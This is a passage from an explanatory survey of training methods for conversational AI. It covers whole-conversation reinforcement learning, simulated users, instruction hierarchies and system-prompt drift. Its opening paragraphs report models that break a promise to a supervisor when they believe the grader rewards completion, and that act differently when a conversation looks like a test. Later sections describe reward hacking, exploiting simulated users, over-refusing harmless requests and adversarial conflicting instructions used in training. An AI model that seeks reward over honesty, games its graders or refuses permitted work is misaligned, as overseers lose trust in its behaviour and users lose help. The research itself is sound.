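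A test of honesty showed the same change. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and the developer's leadership wants honesty, and 9 percent of the time when those preferences were reversed. For an early version, the rates were 40 and 24 percent. On the log-odds scale, the gap is about 4.2 for the late version and 0.7 for the early one. The 87 percent is close to the late version's rate before it trained on any documents, so learning that its developers wanted honesty had little effect, and it was honest mainly when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

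Training on reward hacking also strengthened the tendency. The average shift toward the grader's coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) had likewise taught a model about errors in RLHF reward models and then trained it to exploit them, to test whether auditors could discover this hidden objective.

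The finding may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports trying the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and not finding the effect. This was a course project on one model family, and the training differed from o3's, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result. But it is evidence against the idea that such training automatically produces reward-seeking, as is the small gap in the unmodified Kimi K2.5.

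Researchers are starting to develop a theory of when reward-seeking appears. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, breaks down changes in how common a trait is by the training pressures behind them. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

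Training on varied tasks favors general strategies over task-specific tricks. Suppose training makes 1,000 updates. If they all come from one kind of task, a trick for that task and a general habit of working out what the grader wants can each be reinforced up to 1,000 times. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each trick can be reinforced only up to ten times, but the general habit can still be reinforced up to 1,000 times. This is awkward for developers, because InstructDial and its successors used variety to make models follow instructions they had not seen before. Doing what the user intends is also a general strategy, so variety favors it too. Which of the two strategies spreads faster depends on how often they earn different rewards, and a grader that misjudges what users want gives reward-seeking the advantage.

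In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried training directly for better general traits. They used reinforcement learning in realistic situations from health, science, education and other fields, rewarding truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and acceptance of correction. This reduced reward hacking and deception outside the fields used in training. The result is encouraging, but a reward-seeking model could produce part of it by learning that graders now reward honesty. Changing a model's beliefs about the grader before and after such training would help show how much of the improvement comes from reward-seeking.

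Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to coding, though they expect that a chat model trained with RLHF may be most aware of rewards in conversation. The warning sign would be a careers assistant that patiently questions the nurse whenever a conversation looks like a test, but tells ordinary users to resign.

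## Rewarding whole conversations

A rater who compares two single replies to the nurse has to guess what the nurse would have said next. Developers can remove the guess by continuing the conversation, usually with a language model playing the user, and rewarding the assistant for the outcome. A question that takes time can then still increase the reward if it improves the outcome. But developers have to work out which of many messages deserves the reward, and they have to find a user for thousands of practice conversations.

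### The conversation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a sequence of choices as a *Markov decision process*. In a conversation, its parts are:

- The *state* is everything the next message can depend on: the goal and what both parties have written so far.
- The *action* is one whole message from the model.
- The *transition* is the user's answer, which joins the history and makes the next state. The model influences this answer but does not control it.
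- The *reward* is a number that arrives after each of the model's messages, only at the end, or both.

If g is the goal, u_t the user's message at turn t and a_t the model's reply to it, the state before that reply is

$$s_t = (g,\; u_1, a_1,\; u_2, a_2,\; \dots,\; u_t)$$

and training tries to raise the expected value of the total reward from that point on:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

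Here T is the last turn, r_k is the reward at turn k, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.95, a reward ten turns away counts about 60 percent as much as an immediate one. In standard RLHF, T is 1, so the episode ends before the user can reply.

The goal can be the assistant's own, like the careers service's instructions, or the user's. A user's goal is often hidden from the model, which has to ask questions to discover it. The training program has access to it and uses it to score the result.

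### Which message earned the result

Suppose the nurse's real trouble is a new rota of night shifts. The careers service gives a reward of 1 if the conversation ends with a plan that the nurse chose, and 0 if it doesn't. The assistant succeeds 70 percent of the time if the nurse has told it about the rota, and 20 percent of the time if not. The numbers are invented.

| First reply | Raters' score for the reply alone | Chance that the nurse explains | Chance of a plan the nurse chose |
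|---|---|---|---|
| "Try the course part-time before you resign." | 2 | 30% | 35% |
| "What has changed at work?" | 1 | 80% | 60% |

Advice wins the single-reply comparison and the question wins on the final result. The whole difference comes from the nurse's answer.

To turn this into training, let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward if the model sends message a in state s and then carries on as usual. Let V(s) be the average of Q over the messages the model might send. The *advantage* of a message is the difference:

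$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

If the assistant gives advice three times out of four, V is 0.75 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.60, or about 0.41. The question has an advantage of +0.19 and advice −0.06, so training makes the assistant more likely to ask the question.

In practice nobody knows Q, and one conversation yields only a 1 or a 0. If a ten-message conversation ends well, the simplest method reinforces all ten messages, including a clumsy one that the nurse forgave. The difficulty of telling which messages helped is called the *credit assignment* problem. Clumsy messages appear in failed conversations more often than good messages do, so the errors average out, but only over many conversations. Even with three simulated endings for each reply, the question in the table would come out ahead only 60 percent of the time, behind 15 percent of the time, and tied 25 percent of the time.

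### Preferences over finished conversations

A careers service may have no score for a finished conversation, but a judge can still say which of two conversations is better. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) extends preference training to this case. It compares whole conversations rather than individual messages because a message's quality depends on what follows it. For example, a seller's high opening price may look bad by itself but be part of a good strategy.

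The KL penalty carries over neatly. The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of the model's messages and of the user's answers. The user's part is the same whichever model is talking, so it cancels in the ratio between the trained model and the reference model. What remains is a sum of ordinary penalties, one for each turn:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{whole conversation}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

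A developer can therefore apply the penalty without any model of how users choose their words. The best model also has the same form as in single-reply RLHF, except that Q takes the place of the reward:

$$P^*(a \mid s) \;\propto\; P_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

In the invented example, with β at 0.1 and ignoring the penalties on later turns, the share of first replies that ask the question would rise from 25 to 80 percent.

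Lang and colleagues' method, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), computes Q from preferences. The current model holds two conversations on the same topic, and a preference model estimates which one a judge would choose. Training then makes the messages in the preferred conversation more likely, using a second network that estimates at each turn how well the conversation is going. MTPO aims for a model that no other model could beat more than half the time, after accounting for the KL penalties. The team proved that an idealized version of the method converges to that model.

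The test was a teaching task in which a teacher model explains a topic to a student without knowing how that student learns best, such as by discussion. In one sample conversation, the teacher insists on lecturing about the periodic table until the student gives up. In another, the teacher agrees to try a discussion, and the student follows. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the example dialogues, and the team fine-tuned small T5 models on them to play both parts. The student was a trained user simulator, whereas most later projects prompt a general-purpose model to act as the user.

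The team compared this with two ways of judging single replies. In the first, a judge saw two replies at the same turn and had to consider their effect on the rest of the conversation. In the second, a program continued the conversation to its end from each reply, and the judge compared the endings.

In comparisons judged by Gemini, RLHF with a whole-conversation reward beat the first single-reply method 82 percent of the time at 3 billion parameters, and the best version of MTPO beat that whole-conversation RLHF 86 percent of the time. At 770 million parameters the figures were 55 and 71 percent, so the evidence for whole-conversation feedback, apart from the new algorithm, comes mainly from the larger model. The second single-reply method used finished conversations but did no better than the first according to a smaller judge. Lang and colleagues suggest this is because an estimate of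 where a reply leads goes out of date as the teacher changes.

The smaller judge's results also show why a direct comparison can be better than a score. The judge preferred single-reply RLHF to the instruction-tuned teacher 84 percent of the time, and whole-conversation RLHF to single-reply RLHF 60 percent of the time. If each model had one Bradley-Terry score, these rates would imply that whole-conversation RLHF beats the teacher about 88 percent of the time, but the actual rate was 79 percent. Averaging over varied conversations can produce such a gap even when nothing is wrong, but no single score per model can reproduce all three rates.

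A second task had a measurable goal, the price a car dealer gets from a customer. MTPO used only comparisons of which of two negotiations had gone better, and scored 58.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the price itself scored 58.4, and RLHF with a reward model scored 53.2. Training on comparisons worked about as well here as training on the price, which is encouraging for goals where people can rank results but not measure them.

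Models wrote the dialogues, simulated the students, labeled the comparisons and judged the results, with no human involvement. The judge was instructed to look for clear, enthusiastic teaching and active participation, and nobody tested what a student had learned. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn another model's preferences over whole conversations, but it provides little evidence about teaching.

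### CollabLLM: simulating the next few turns

A different way to assign credit is to branch. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, stop the conversation at one reply, simulate what could follow, and score the reply by where it leads:

$$\mathrm{MR}(a_t \mid s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\big[R(\text{history} + a_t + \text{future})\big]$$

The training program simulates three continuations of the conversation after each candidate reply, each up to two turns long, and averages their scores. Replies with better scores become the preferred examples in DPO pairs, or the score is used as the reward in PPO. The score R has three parts. The first measures how well the final product meets the user's goal, for example by running finished code against tests. The second is a small penalty for every token the user reads or writes, capped at 1 in total. The third is a model judge's rating,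 from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was.

GPT-4o-mini played the user. Its prompt contained the goal and instructions to behave like a busy person who starts with a vague request, saves effort and makes occasional mistakes. For example, a user who wanted 500 words on climate change with references would just ask for an essay on climate change.

A real coding conversation resembles the nurse example. The user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gave code immediately, but the code also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other reply asked about these choices first. A judge of helpfulness preferred the first reply. Both scored zero when the code was tested, because the first reply's program was wrong and the second reply contained no code. With two or three simulated turns added, the second reply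 scored far higher, because the answer to its question led to a program that passed every test.

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with the original model prompted to ask clarifying questions. The last column shows results for the version that kept simulating new conversation continuations with the current model during DPO.

| Task and score | Starting model | With the prompt | After training |
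|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: word overlap with a target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding: share of programs that pass | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: share of correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The reported 18.5 percent improvement in task performance is the average of relative gains of 5.1, 18.2 and 32.0 percent over the prompted model. The absolute gains are two to four points. They are still more reliable than most results in this area because a program ran the code and a formula counted the overlapping words, though a model graded the mathematics and all the users were simulated. The 46.3 percent gain in "interactivity" deserves less weight because the training reward included a model judge's score for the same quality.

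On the document task, the team also trained with the same three-part score but without look-ahead. This did worse, so the benefit came at least partly from the simulated turns. Wu and colleagues also argue that methods like MTPO only learn which replies correlate with good endings, while branching measures what a reply causes. That seems too strong, because MTPO also has the current model try new messages and reinforces them according to what follows. Branching does have the advantage of holding the earlier conversation fixed, which removes much of the noise.

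The best evidence for CollabLLM comes from a study in which 201 paid workers each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight exchanges. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent. People using it also finished 10.4 percent faster than those using the starting model and 15.6 percent faster than those using the prompted one, which some participants found repetitive. Ratings of the starting model fell as conversations went on, and one participant complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything."

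Only the participants rated their own documents, so the study measures satisfaction and time more than the quality of the documents. Flattery can also raise satisfaction, but it is an unlikely explanation here because people preferred the assistant that questioned them.

After training, the model asked more clarifying questions but was not much better at choosing when to ask them. The team tested the coding-trained model on questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16 percent before training, and on 28 percent of the clear ones, up from 10 percent. Ambiguous questions were 1.9 times as likely as clear ones to prompt a request for clarification, compared with 1.7 times before training and 3.5 times for GPT-4o, which seldom asked. A careers assistant trained this way would ask the nurse more questions,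 sometimes about things the nurse had already made plain. One participant in the user study complained of this.

### Rewards at every turn

Simulated futures are expensive, and a single reward at the end is a weak signal. The remaining option is to score every message as it comes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, combined this with a final reward. Their models play characters who each have a private goal, such as persuading a friend to play a board game faster without giving offense. The reward at turn t is

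$$r_t = 0.3 \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_{t,i}\, c_{t,i} \;+\; \begin{cases} R_{\text{final}} & \text{at the last turn} \\ 0 & \text{before it} \end{cases}$$

After each message, a model writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria for each of six qualities, and c is the share of criteria passed. Two qualities concern the goal (whether the message advances it and whether the tactic suits the moment), and the others are care for the relationship, staying in character, coherence and the quality of the message as a turn. The weights w change as the conversation develops, with rapport counting for more early on and the goal for more in the middle.

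The team removed parts of this reward one at a time and retrained Qwen2.5-7B each time, with GPT-5.5 playing the other character. A model judged whether Qwen's character had reached its goal and rated the change in the other character's regard for it from −1 to 1.

| Training | Goal reached | Change in relationship |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 52.5% | 0.458 |
| Final reward only | 53.2% | 0.460 |
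| All but the score for advancing the goal | 55.3% | 0.486 |
| All but the score for care of the relationship | 61.8% | 0.401 |
| Full reward | 63.3% | 0.516 |

Without the turn-by-turn score for advancing the goal, the model lost about three-quarters of its gain in reaching the goal, even though the final reward for success remained. It was still friendlier than the starting model. When two objectives conflict, models evidently drift toward the one that is still rewarded at every turn.

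The near-total failure of training on the final reward alone is harder to reconcile with MTPO, which used only a final reward. One likely reason is that SocialRL's judge marks each attempt only as a success or failure. As with all-or-nothing rubrics, the model then learns nothing from a scenario in which every attempt fails, whereas MTPO's comparisons can still rank one failed attempt above another. The tasks and models also differ too much to establish the cause.

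SocialRL also suggests that the baseline used to judge a message matters. GRPO, a popular algorithm that saves memory, compares each attempt with a group average, while PPO trains a network to estimate V for the particular state. Suppose a conversation has turned into a quarrel with a 10 percent chance of success, and a kind remark raises it to 30 percent. The remark looks like a mistake compared with a group average of 50 percent, but it improved on the 10 percent chance before it. With the same rewards, the model reached its goal in 63.3 percent of dialogues when trained with PPO and 53.4 percent when trained with GRPO. This comparison covers only one model and one partner, and other teams still choose GRPO.

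Across four benchmarks and four trained models, SocialRL raised goal achievement by an average of 9.2 percentage points. But on the hardest scenarios with GPT-5.5 as partner, Qwen3-8B's goal score fell from 6.58 to 5.94 out of 10 and Gemma-3-4B's from 7.05 to 6.22. All the partners and judges were models, but three annotators checked the judging on 100 dialogues, and their ratings of whether the goal had been reached had a 0.93 correlation with the judge's. This supports the judge's scoring of transcripts, but it doesn't show that a human friend would have reacted as GPT-5.5 did.

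Rewarding every turn also creates an incentive to prolong a conversation rather than complete its goal. A ten-turn dialogue can earn up to 3 points for good turns but, if success scores 1, only 1 point for success. A dialogue can also end early once the goal is complete, so a quick success forfeits the points that later turns could have earned. The trained models did succeed more often, so this incentive did not dominate, but a developer who copies the reward weights should watch for long, pleasant conversations that make no progress toward the goal.

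The judge's definition of success needs the same attention. In the board-game scene, the untrained model was merely agreeable, and the slow player proposed a one-minute limit unprompted. The judge scored this as a failure because the model's character was supposed to propose a solution. The trained model suggested a timer and got agreement on ninety seconds, which the judge scored as a success. That standard suits a negotiator but would be backward for the careers service, where the best possible outcome is that a nurse comes up with a plan unprompted.

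### Rewarding the change in a goal score

Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, measure progress more directly on the same kind of role-play. A model judge rates how far the goal has been achieved, from 0 to 10, before and after each message. The reward depends on the change as a share of the room available:

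$$r = \frac{1+\hat{g}}{2}, \qquad \hat{g} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{10 - \text{before}} & \text{if the score rises or stays level} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{\text{before}} & \text{if it falls} \end{cases}$$

A message that raises the score from 4 to 7 closes half the remaining distance to 10 and earns 0.75, as does one that raises it from 8 to 9. A message that leaves the score unchanged earns 0.5.

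The judge's ratings are noisy. When the team made trivial edits to a conversation, such as adding a space, the ratings had a variance of up to 0.6. The training program therefore samples eight replies and computes the variance of their goal scores. If it is above 0.3, the program rewards progress toward the goal. Otherwise it treats the differences as noise and rewards how well each reply carries out a short strategy that the model wrote beforehand. This makes sense for greetings and thanks, which a conversation needs even though they don't advance the goal.

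The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 8.78 out of 10 for reaching its goal, with GPT-4o as both partner and judge. GPT-4o in the same role scored 8.19, and a version trained with the same goal reward on every message scored 8.56. When the team removed the goal reward from the replies, the goal score in a separate set of comparisons fell from 7.63 to 7.21, while the relationship score barely changed, from 3.40 to 3.39.

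In another trial, the model predicted whether each turn was social or goal-directed, and this prediction determined which reward applied. After about 50 training steps, the model labeled every turn social, and it ended up worse at reaching its goals than before reinforcement learning. The team attributes this to the different scales of the two rewards, but whatever the cause, a model should not choose which reward it is trained on.

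The method is also limited in how it rewards questions, because it compares the goal score just before a message with the score just after it, when the user hasn't yet answered. "What has changed at work?" achieves nothing until the nurse replies, and the model earns no reward for that reply. To credit the question, the judge would have to anticipate the answer. The team does reward strategies partly on a forecast of how both sides would behave, which helps, but the forecast is a model's guess, whereas CollabLLM at least simulates the turns. The human check also concerned isolated turns, and it was small, with three linguistics students choosing the best strategies and replies for 50 conversations.

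### InteractCS-RL: putting a limit on cost

A customer-service agent could please nearly everyone by handing out refunds. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, call the results "false successes": problems that the agent solves by overspending. They work at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, and their method, InteractCS-RL, treats cost as a limit. The model should earn as much reward as possible while its average cost stays within a budget δ:

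$$\max_\theta\; J_{\text{reward}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{cost}}(\theta) \le \delta$$

Each turn's training signal adds the user's satisfaction at the end of the conversation to a score for service norms such as empathy and compliance at that turn, then subtracts a penalty λ if the agent took a costly action. A model judge scores each norm 0, 0.5 or 1. After each training step, the program raises λ if average spending is over budget and lowers it if spending is under budget. To avoid overshooting, the size of the adjustment depends on the current gap between spending and budget, the accumulated gap and how fast the gap is changing.

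Suppose a refund would bring satisfaction of 0.9, and a clear explanation with an apology 0.7. While λ is below 0.2, the refund earns more. Once overspending has pushed λ to 0.3, the refund earns 0.6, less than the explanation. The refund still earns more when only a refund will do and an explanation would score 0.2, so the agent learns to give refunds where they improve satisfaction most.

For the careers service, the scarce resource might be appointments with a human adviser. A limit is easier to set than a weight, because the service knows it has forty appointments a week but not how many points of user satisfaction each is worth. But the limit applies only to the average, so the service policy needs a rule to prevent wasteful decisions in individual conversations.

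Gao and colleagues report that the agent outperformed imitation training, other reinforcement learning methods and leading closed models in a food-delivery setting, and that the training carried over to a public benchmark of service agents that use tools. The training reward is less reassuring, because the model that plays the customer also gives the final satisfaction score.

### Practicing on simulated users

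None of these systems learned from live conversations with people, because training takes so many conversations that using people would be too expensive. CollabLLM's training set for documents covers 2,303 turns, each with at least two candidate replies and three short continuations per reply. That makes at least 13,800 continuations for one task and a small model. The team paid $10 per conversation in its user study. SocialRL's training used 106,000 simulated dialogues, with a 35-billion-parameter model scoring the messages.

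| System | The other speaker in training | Reward after each message | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTPO | A small model fine-tuned on example dialogues | None | Preference between two whole conversations |
| CollabLLM | GPT-4o-mini with a hidden goal | Average score of simulated futures | None separately |
| SocialRL | A language model with its own character and goal | Six qualities, with changing weights | Success |
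| Goal-score rewards | None; the model answers within recorded dialogues | Change in goal score, or fit with the strategy | None |
| InteractCS-RL | A model with one of many customer profiles | Service norms, minus cost | The simulated customer's satisfaction |

Some of what raises the reward will be specific to the simulated user. CollabLLM's simulated writer had the finished target article in its prompt. It was told not to copy the article, but each answer could still reveal a little of it, so asking questions was bound to improve the overlap score. A nurse has no finished plan to reveal, and may not know what they want to do because they came for help deciding.

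A simulated user also never gets tired. CollabLLM compensates by penalizing tokens, but in coding and mathematics conversations the penalty reaches its maximum at 2,000 tokens, so further questions add nothing to it. The trained model's own messages averaged 2,370 tokens per mathematics conversation.

Simulated satisfaction is the easiest reward to exploit, since a model that plays a customer may reward apologies and sympathetic phrases that a hungry person would find irritating. InteractCS-RL varies its simulated customers by drawing their traits from real service logs, including how much they disclose and how they behave in a conflict. This makes it harder for the assistant to exploit one customer's quirks, but it doesn't remove quirks that all the customers share because one language model plays them. The negotiator that gained points against its simulated partner and lost them against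 people had this problem. A developer can easily check for it by testing the assistant on a second simulator that uses a different model and is kept out of training. If the assistant's success rate rises with the first simulator but not with the second, it has learned to exploit the first simulator's quirks.

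## Stating the objective in a system prompt and keeping it in force

The training described so far changes a model's parameters, which suits objectives that all its users share. A careers service rarely trains a model of its own. It rents one that also works for banks, schools and games companies, and writes its objectives in the system prompt. If s is that prompt and x is the conversation so far, the reply y comes from

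$$P_\theta(y \mid s, x)$$

The parameters θ are the same for every customer, and only s differs.

The model conditions on the system prompt as it does on any other text. Pretraining doesn't teach it to give instructions at the start of a conversation priority over later requests, so the company that trains the model has to teach it to treat the prompt as binding. The careers service then has to check whether the model still follows the prompt thirty messages later.

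### Which instruction comes first

OpenAI uses the source of each instruction to settle conflicts, such as the one between the nurse's "just tell me whether to quit" and the careers service's "ask before advising". OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks the provider's system message first, then the developer's message, then the user's, and last any text a tool returns, such as a web page. The careers service's prompt would count as a developer message. In OpenAI's example, a developer has told a math tutor not to give answers away. A student asks for just the solution to an equation, and the correct reply factors the equation and leaves the last step to the student.

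Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule as a set of permitted replies that shrinks with each instruction. Let B₀ be all possible replies, and let C_i be the replies that satisfy source i, counting down from the most trusted source:

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some reply satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the careers service limits replies to two sentences and the nurse asks for Spanish, the model can follow both instructions by replying with two sentences in Spanish. If the nurse asks for five paragraphs, no reply can satisfy both instructions, so the formula discards the nurse's request. Taken literally, the formula would also discard the Spanish if the nurse asked for five paragraphs in Spanish. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues,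 2025) sets a more sensible standard, under which the model declines only the conflicting part of a request and carries out the rest.

### Training on conflicts that a program can grade

Reinforcement learning seems well suited to teaching these priorities, since developers can show the model conflicting instructions and reward it for following the more trusted one, but the reward can be misleading. A model may fail because the instruction was too hard, and training would then penalize it as if it had got the priorities wrong. A language model acting as judge may misread a subtle conflict. The model may also learn to refuse anything that looks suspicious, which scores well but doesn't help users.

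OpenAI designed IH-Challenge, a training set it released in March 2026, around these problems. Each task has an instruction from a trusted source, such as "Only answer 'Yes' or 'No'", and a less trusted message that conflicts with it. The task is otherwise easy. During training, a second language model writes the conflicting message and tests drafts on the current version of the model being trained, so the conflicts stay difficult as that model improves.

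A short program grades the reply, as with the verifiable rewards for sentence limits. It checks only whether the reply follows the trusted instruction, so the grade stays valid whatever the other message contains. The model can't sway the program with persuasive wording, as it might sway a judge.

To discourage refusals, OpenAI added training tasks in which a harmless request resembles a forbidden one. In one, the trusted instruction includes a password and a note that it is not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to reveal the password. Guo and colleagues also trained a version without these tasks. It scored slightly higher on obeying the trusted instruction, averaging 95.7 percent against 94.1, so a test of obedience alone would have favored it. But it scored 83.1 percent on answering harmless requests, against 95.0 for the model trained with the tasks, and its helpfulness on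 a separate set of safety conversations was 61.3 percent against 77.3.

The full training raised GPT-5 Mini's average from 84.1 to 94.1 percent across 16 tests. The table shows some of the individual results, along with measures of ordinary usefulness.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the developer when the user disagrees | 83% | 95% |
| Follows the system message when the developer disagrees | 86% | 86% |
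| Tutor withholds the answer, as its developer asked | 97% | 99% |
| Answers harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones | 79% | 100% |
| Chat replies preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
| Score for matching users' preferences in style | 46% | 40% |

The training tasks were mostly trivial rules about words and formats, yet the model improved on conversations that only a judge could grade. This matters for rules such as "challenge gently", which no program can check. The tutor test is the closest to such a rule, but it shows little because the model already passed 97 percent of the time. The last two rows show declines, which OpenAI lists under a heading where it claims no loss of capability. Guo and colleagues more accurately call them slight regressions.

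### Treating the system prompt as a limit

*HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to score replies, whereas OpenAI uses programs. In one test case, similar to the careers assistant, the system prompt forbids direct answers and requires the model to respond with questions, but the user wants a fact. The judge scores each reply twice from 0 to 1, once against the system prompt alone and once against the user's request alone, because asking for both scores together could let one influence the other.

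Training then maximizes the user's score while keeping the average system-prompt score at 0.7 or more. The method enforces this minimum with an adjustable weight, much as InteractCS-RL does for refunds.

The results for Llama 3.2 3B on conflicting instructions show why the limit helps. The original model scored 0.61 for following the system prompt and 0.35 for serving the user. Rewarding only system prompt compliance changed those scores to 0.85 and 0.21, while rewarding only service to the user changed them to 0.50 and 0.66. HIPO raised both scores, to 0.70 and 0.56. Instruction tuning and DPO barely changed compliance in these conflicts.

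Unlike IH-Challenge, HIPO can train directly on rules about manner, which is an advantage. But its limit, like the one on refunds, holds only on average. Its models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the same judge scored both the training and the main tests, although other judges largely agreed with it.

Some models may need less training than these results suggest. Zheng and colleagues added a few lines to the prompt telling models to consider how the system prompt and the user's request relate, and to give the system prompt precedence. On a benchmark of conflicting instructions, this raised Qwen3.6-35B's score from 71.1 to 91.0 percent, and reinforcement learning on about 7,000 checkable examples added only 1.5 points more. The older and smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 34.8 to 46.5 percent with the added lines and to 63.5 percent with training. The larger model could evidently already work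 out which instruction should take precedence when prompted to.

The text around an instruction also affects whether a model follows it. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) compares bare conflicting instructions with the same instructions inside realistic material, including a developer's prompt of about 200 words. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models followed the developer's instruction in 76 to 85 percent of the bare cases but only 46 to 70 percent of the realistic ones. In realistic text, nearly every model followed the later of two conflicting lines more than half the time. The test embedded all the instructions at once, so it can't show how much of the drop came from placing the developer's rule in the middle of the prompt. Still, a developer should test the full prompt, because a rule that works alone may fail inside it.

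### Whether the rule lasts

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Kenneth Li and colleagues had pairs of chatbots talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. The paper reported that the models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds, and attributed this partly to attention decay.

A language model gives every earlier token a weight when it writes the next one, and these attention weights sum to one. Suppose the system prompt has S tokens, the conversation has N, and each token of the prompt has a raw score a points above the rest. The prompt's share of the attention is then

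$$\frac{S\,e^{a}}{S\,e^{a} + N}$$

When *a* is 0, a prompt of 100 tokens gets half the attention after 100 tokens of conversation but only 6 percent after 1,600. When *a* is 3, the prompt still gets 56 percent after 1,600. This is a simplification, since real models compute many such sets of weights in every layer, but it shows why a longer conversation dilutes the prompt and how training could compensate.

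More recent models mostly don't show this early decline. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested seven models on StateTrack-Bench, a collection of conversations that each set one lasting rule near the start. The rules cover numbers, format, character, remembered facts and conditions such as a price ceiling. Ordinary questions on the same subject follow, without repeating the rule. Some make the rule easy to break, for example by asking for the pros and cons of several approaches when every reply must have exactly three bullet points. They scored replies at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12.

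Overall scores ranged from 62.4 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100 percent for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, and six of the seven models scored above 90. The average was 90.9 percent at turn 3 and 90.0 percent at turn 12. Gemini's score fell from 64 to 54 percent, a difference of only two or three of the 25 test conversations at each depth.

The most likely reason for the difference from 2024 is that developers have since trained models specifically to follow system prompts and hold longer conversations. The tasks also differ. In Li's experiment, the other chatbot kept presenting a competing character, whereas the user in StateTrack-Bench sets one explicit rule and then cooperates. Neither study measures how much performance drops when users reveal their needs gradually, which is a separate problem.

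Compliance still falls as conversations get longer. In a pilot with 40 scenarios, GPT-5.4's compliance fell from 96 percent at turn 12 to 82.5 percent at turn 50, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's fell from 100 to 95 percent. In another test, six models (excluding Gemini) followed rules about numbers, format and logic 94.4 percent of the time at turn 12 and 90.3 percent at turn 50.

Many conversations can also contain a failure even when the average score stays steady. StateTrack-Bench scores one reply at a time, but the careers service wants every reply to have at most two sentences. If each of twelve replies had an independent 91 percent chance of following the rule, 32 percent of conversations would follow it throughout. The true figure should be higher because failures cluster in particular models and conversations. A service should still count whole conversations as well as single replies.

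### Reciting a rule and following it

For every failed reply, Zhu and Yuan copied the conversation up to that point and asked the model to list its instructions. In 70 of 79 cases (88.6 percent), it could still state the rule it had failed to apply. Excluding Gemini, which accounted for 47 of the failures, the share was 84.4 percent. A developer who asks a deployed assistant for its instructions would therefore learn little about whether it follows them.

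This doesn't rule out attention decay, because a question about the instructions directs attention to them in a way that the nurse's question about night shifts doesn't. But some failures clearly have another cause. At turn 50, the six models could always recite the numerical rules but followed them only 79.2 percent of the time. All five failures involved counting something within the reply, which a model can get wrong even when it remembers the limit.

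The 88.6 percent figure is less certain than it seems. The main score required the reply to answer the user's question as well as follow the rule, so some of the 79 failures may be poor answers that broke no rule. A smaller check also gave very different results on recall. Gemini never stated the rule in ten attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated it once, though it followed the rule in six. In at least one case, Claude had refused to disclose the instruction, so asking a model to recite its rules partly tests whether it is willing to disclose them.

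The benchmark's figures for each kind of rule are also inconsistent. The text gives an average of 88.6 percent for conditional rules, while the table gives 83.5 percent. Both put conditional rules lowest and remembered facts highest, which suggests that a rule such as "ask before advising" may be harder to sustain than a fact such as the user being a nurse.

### Drift toward the default style

A model has more room to drift from an assigned style than from a limit on bullet points. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) gave three models a cold or a sarcastic character and ran each through 100 prewritten conversations of 100 user messages each. They ran the same messages without a character to find each model's default style. A language model then rated all 90,000 replies on 7-point scales for qualities such as empathy and rudeness. The table shows the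 average gap between the assigned character and the default, early and late in the conversation.

| Character | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic, early | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.80 |
| Sarcastic, late | 1.16 | 1.12 | 3.65 |
| Cold, early | 2.71 | 2.61 | 2.97 |
| Cold, late | 1.96 | 2.12 | 2.51 |

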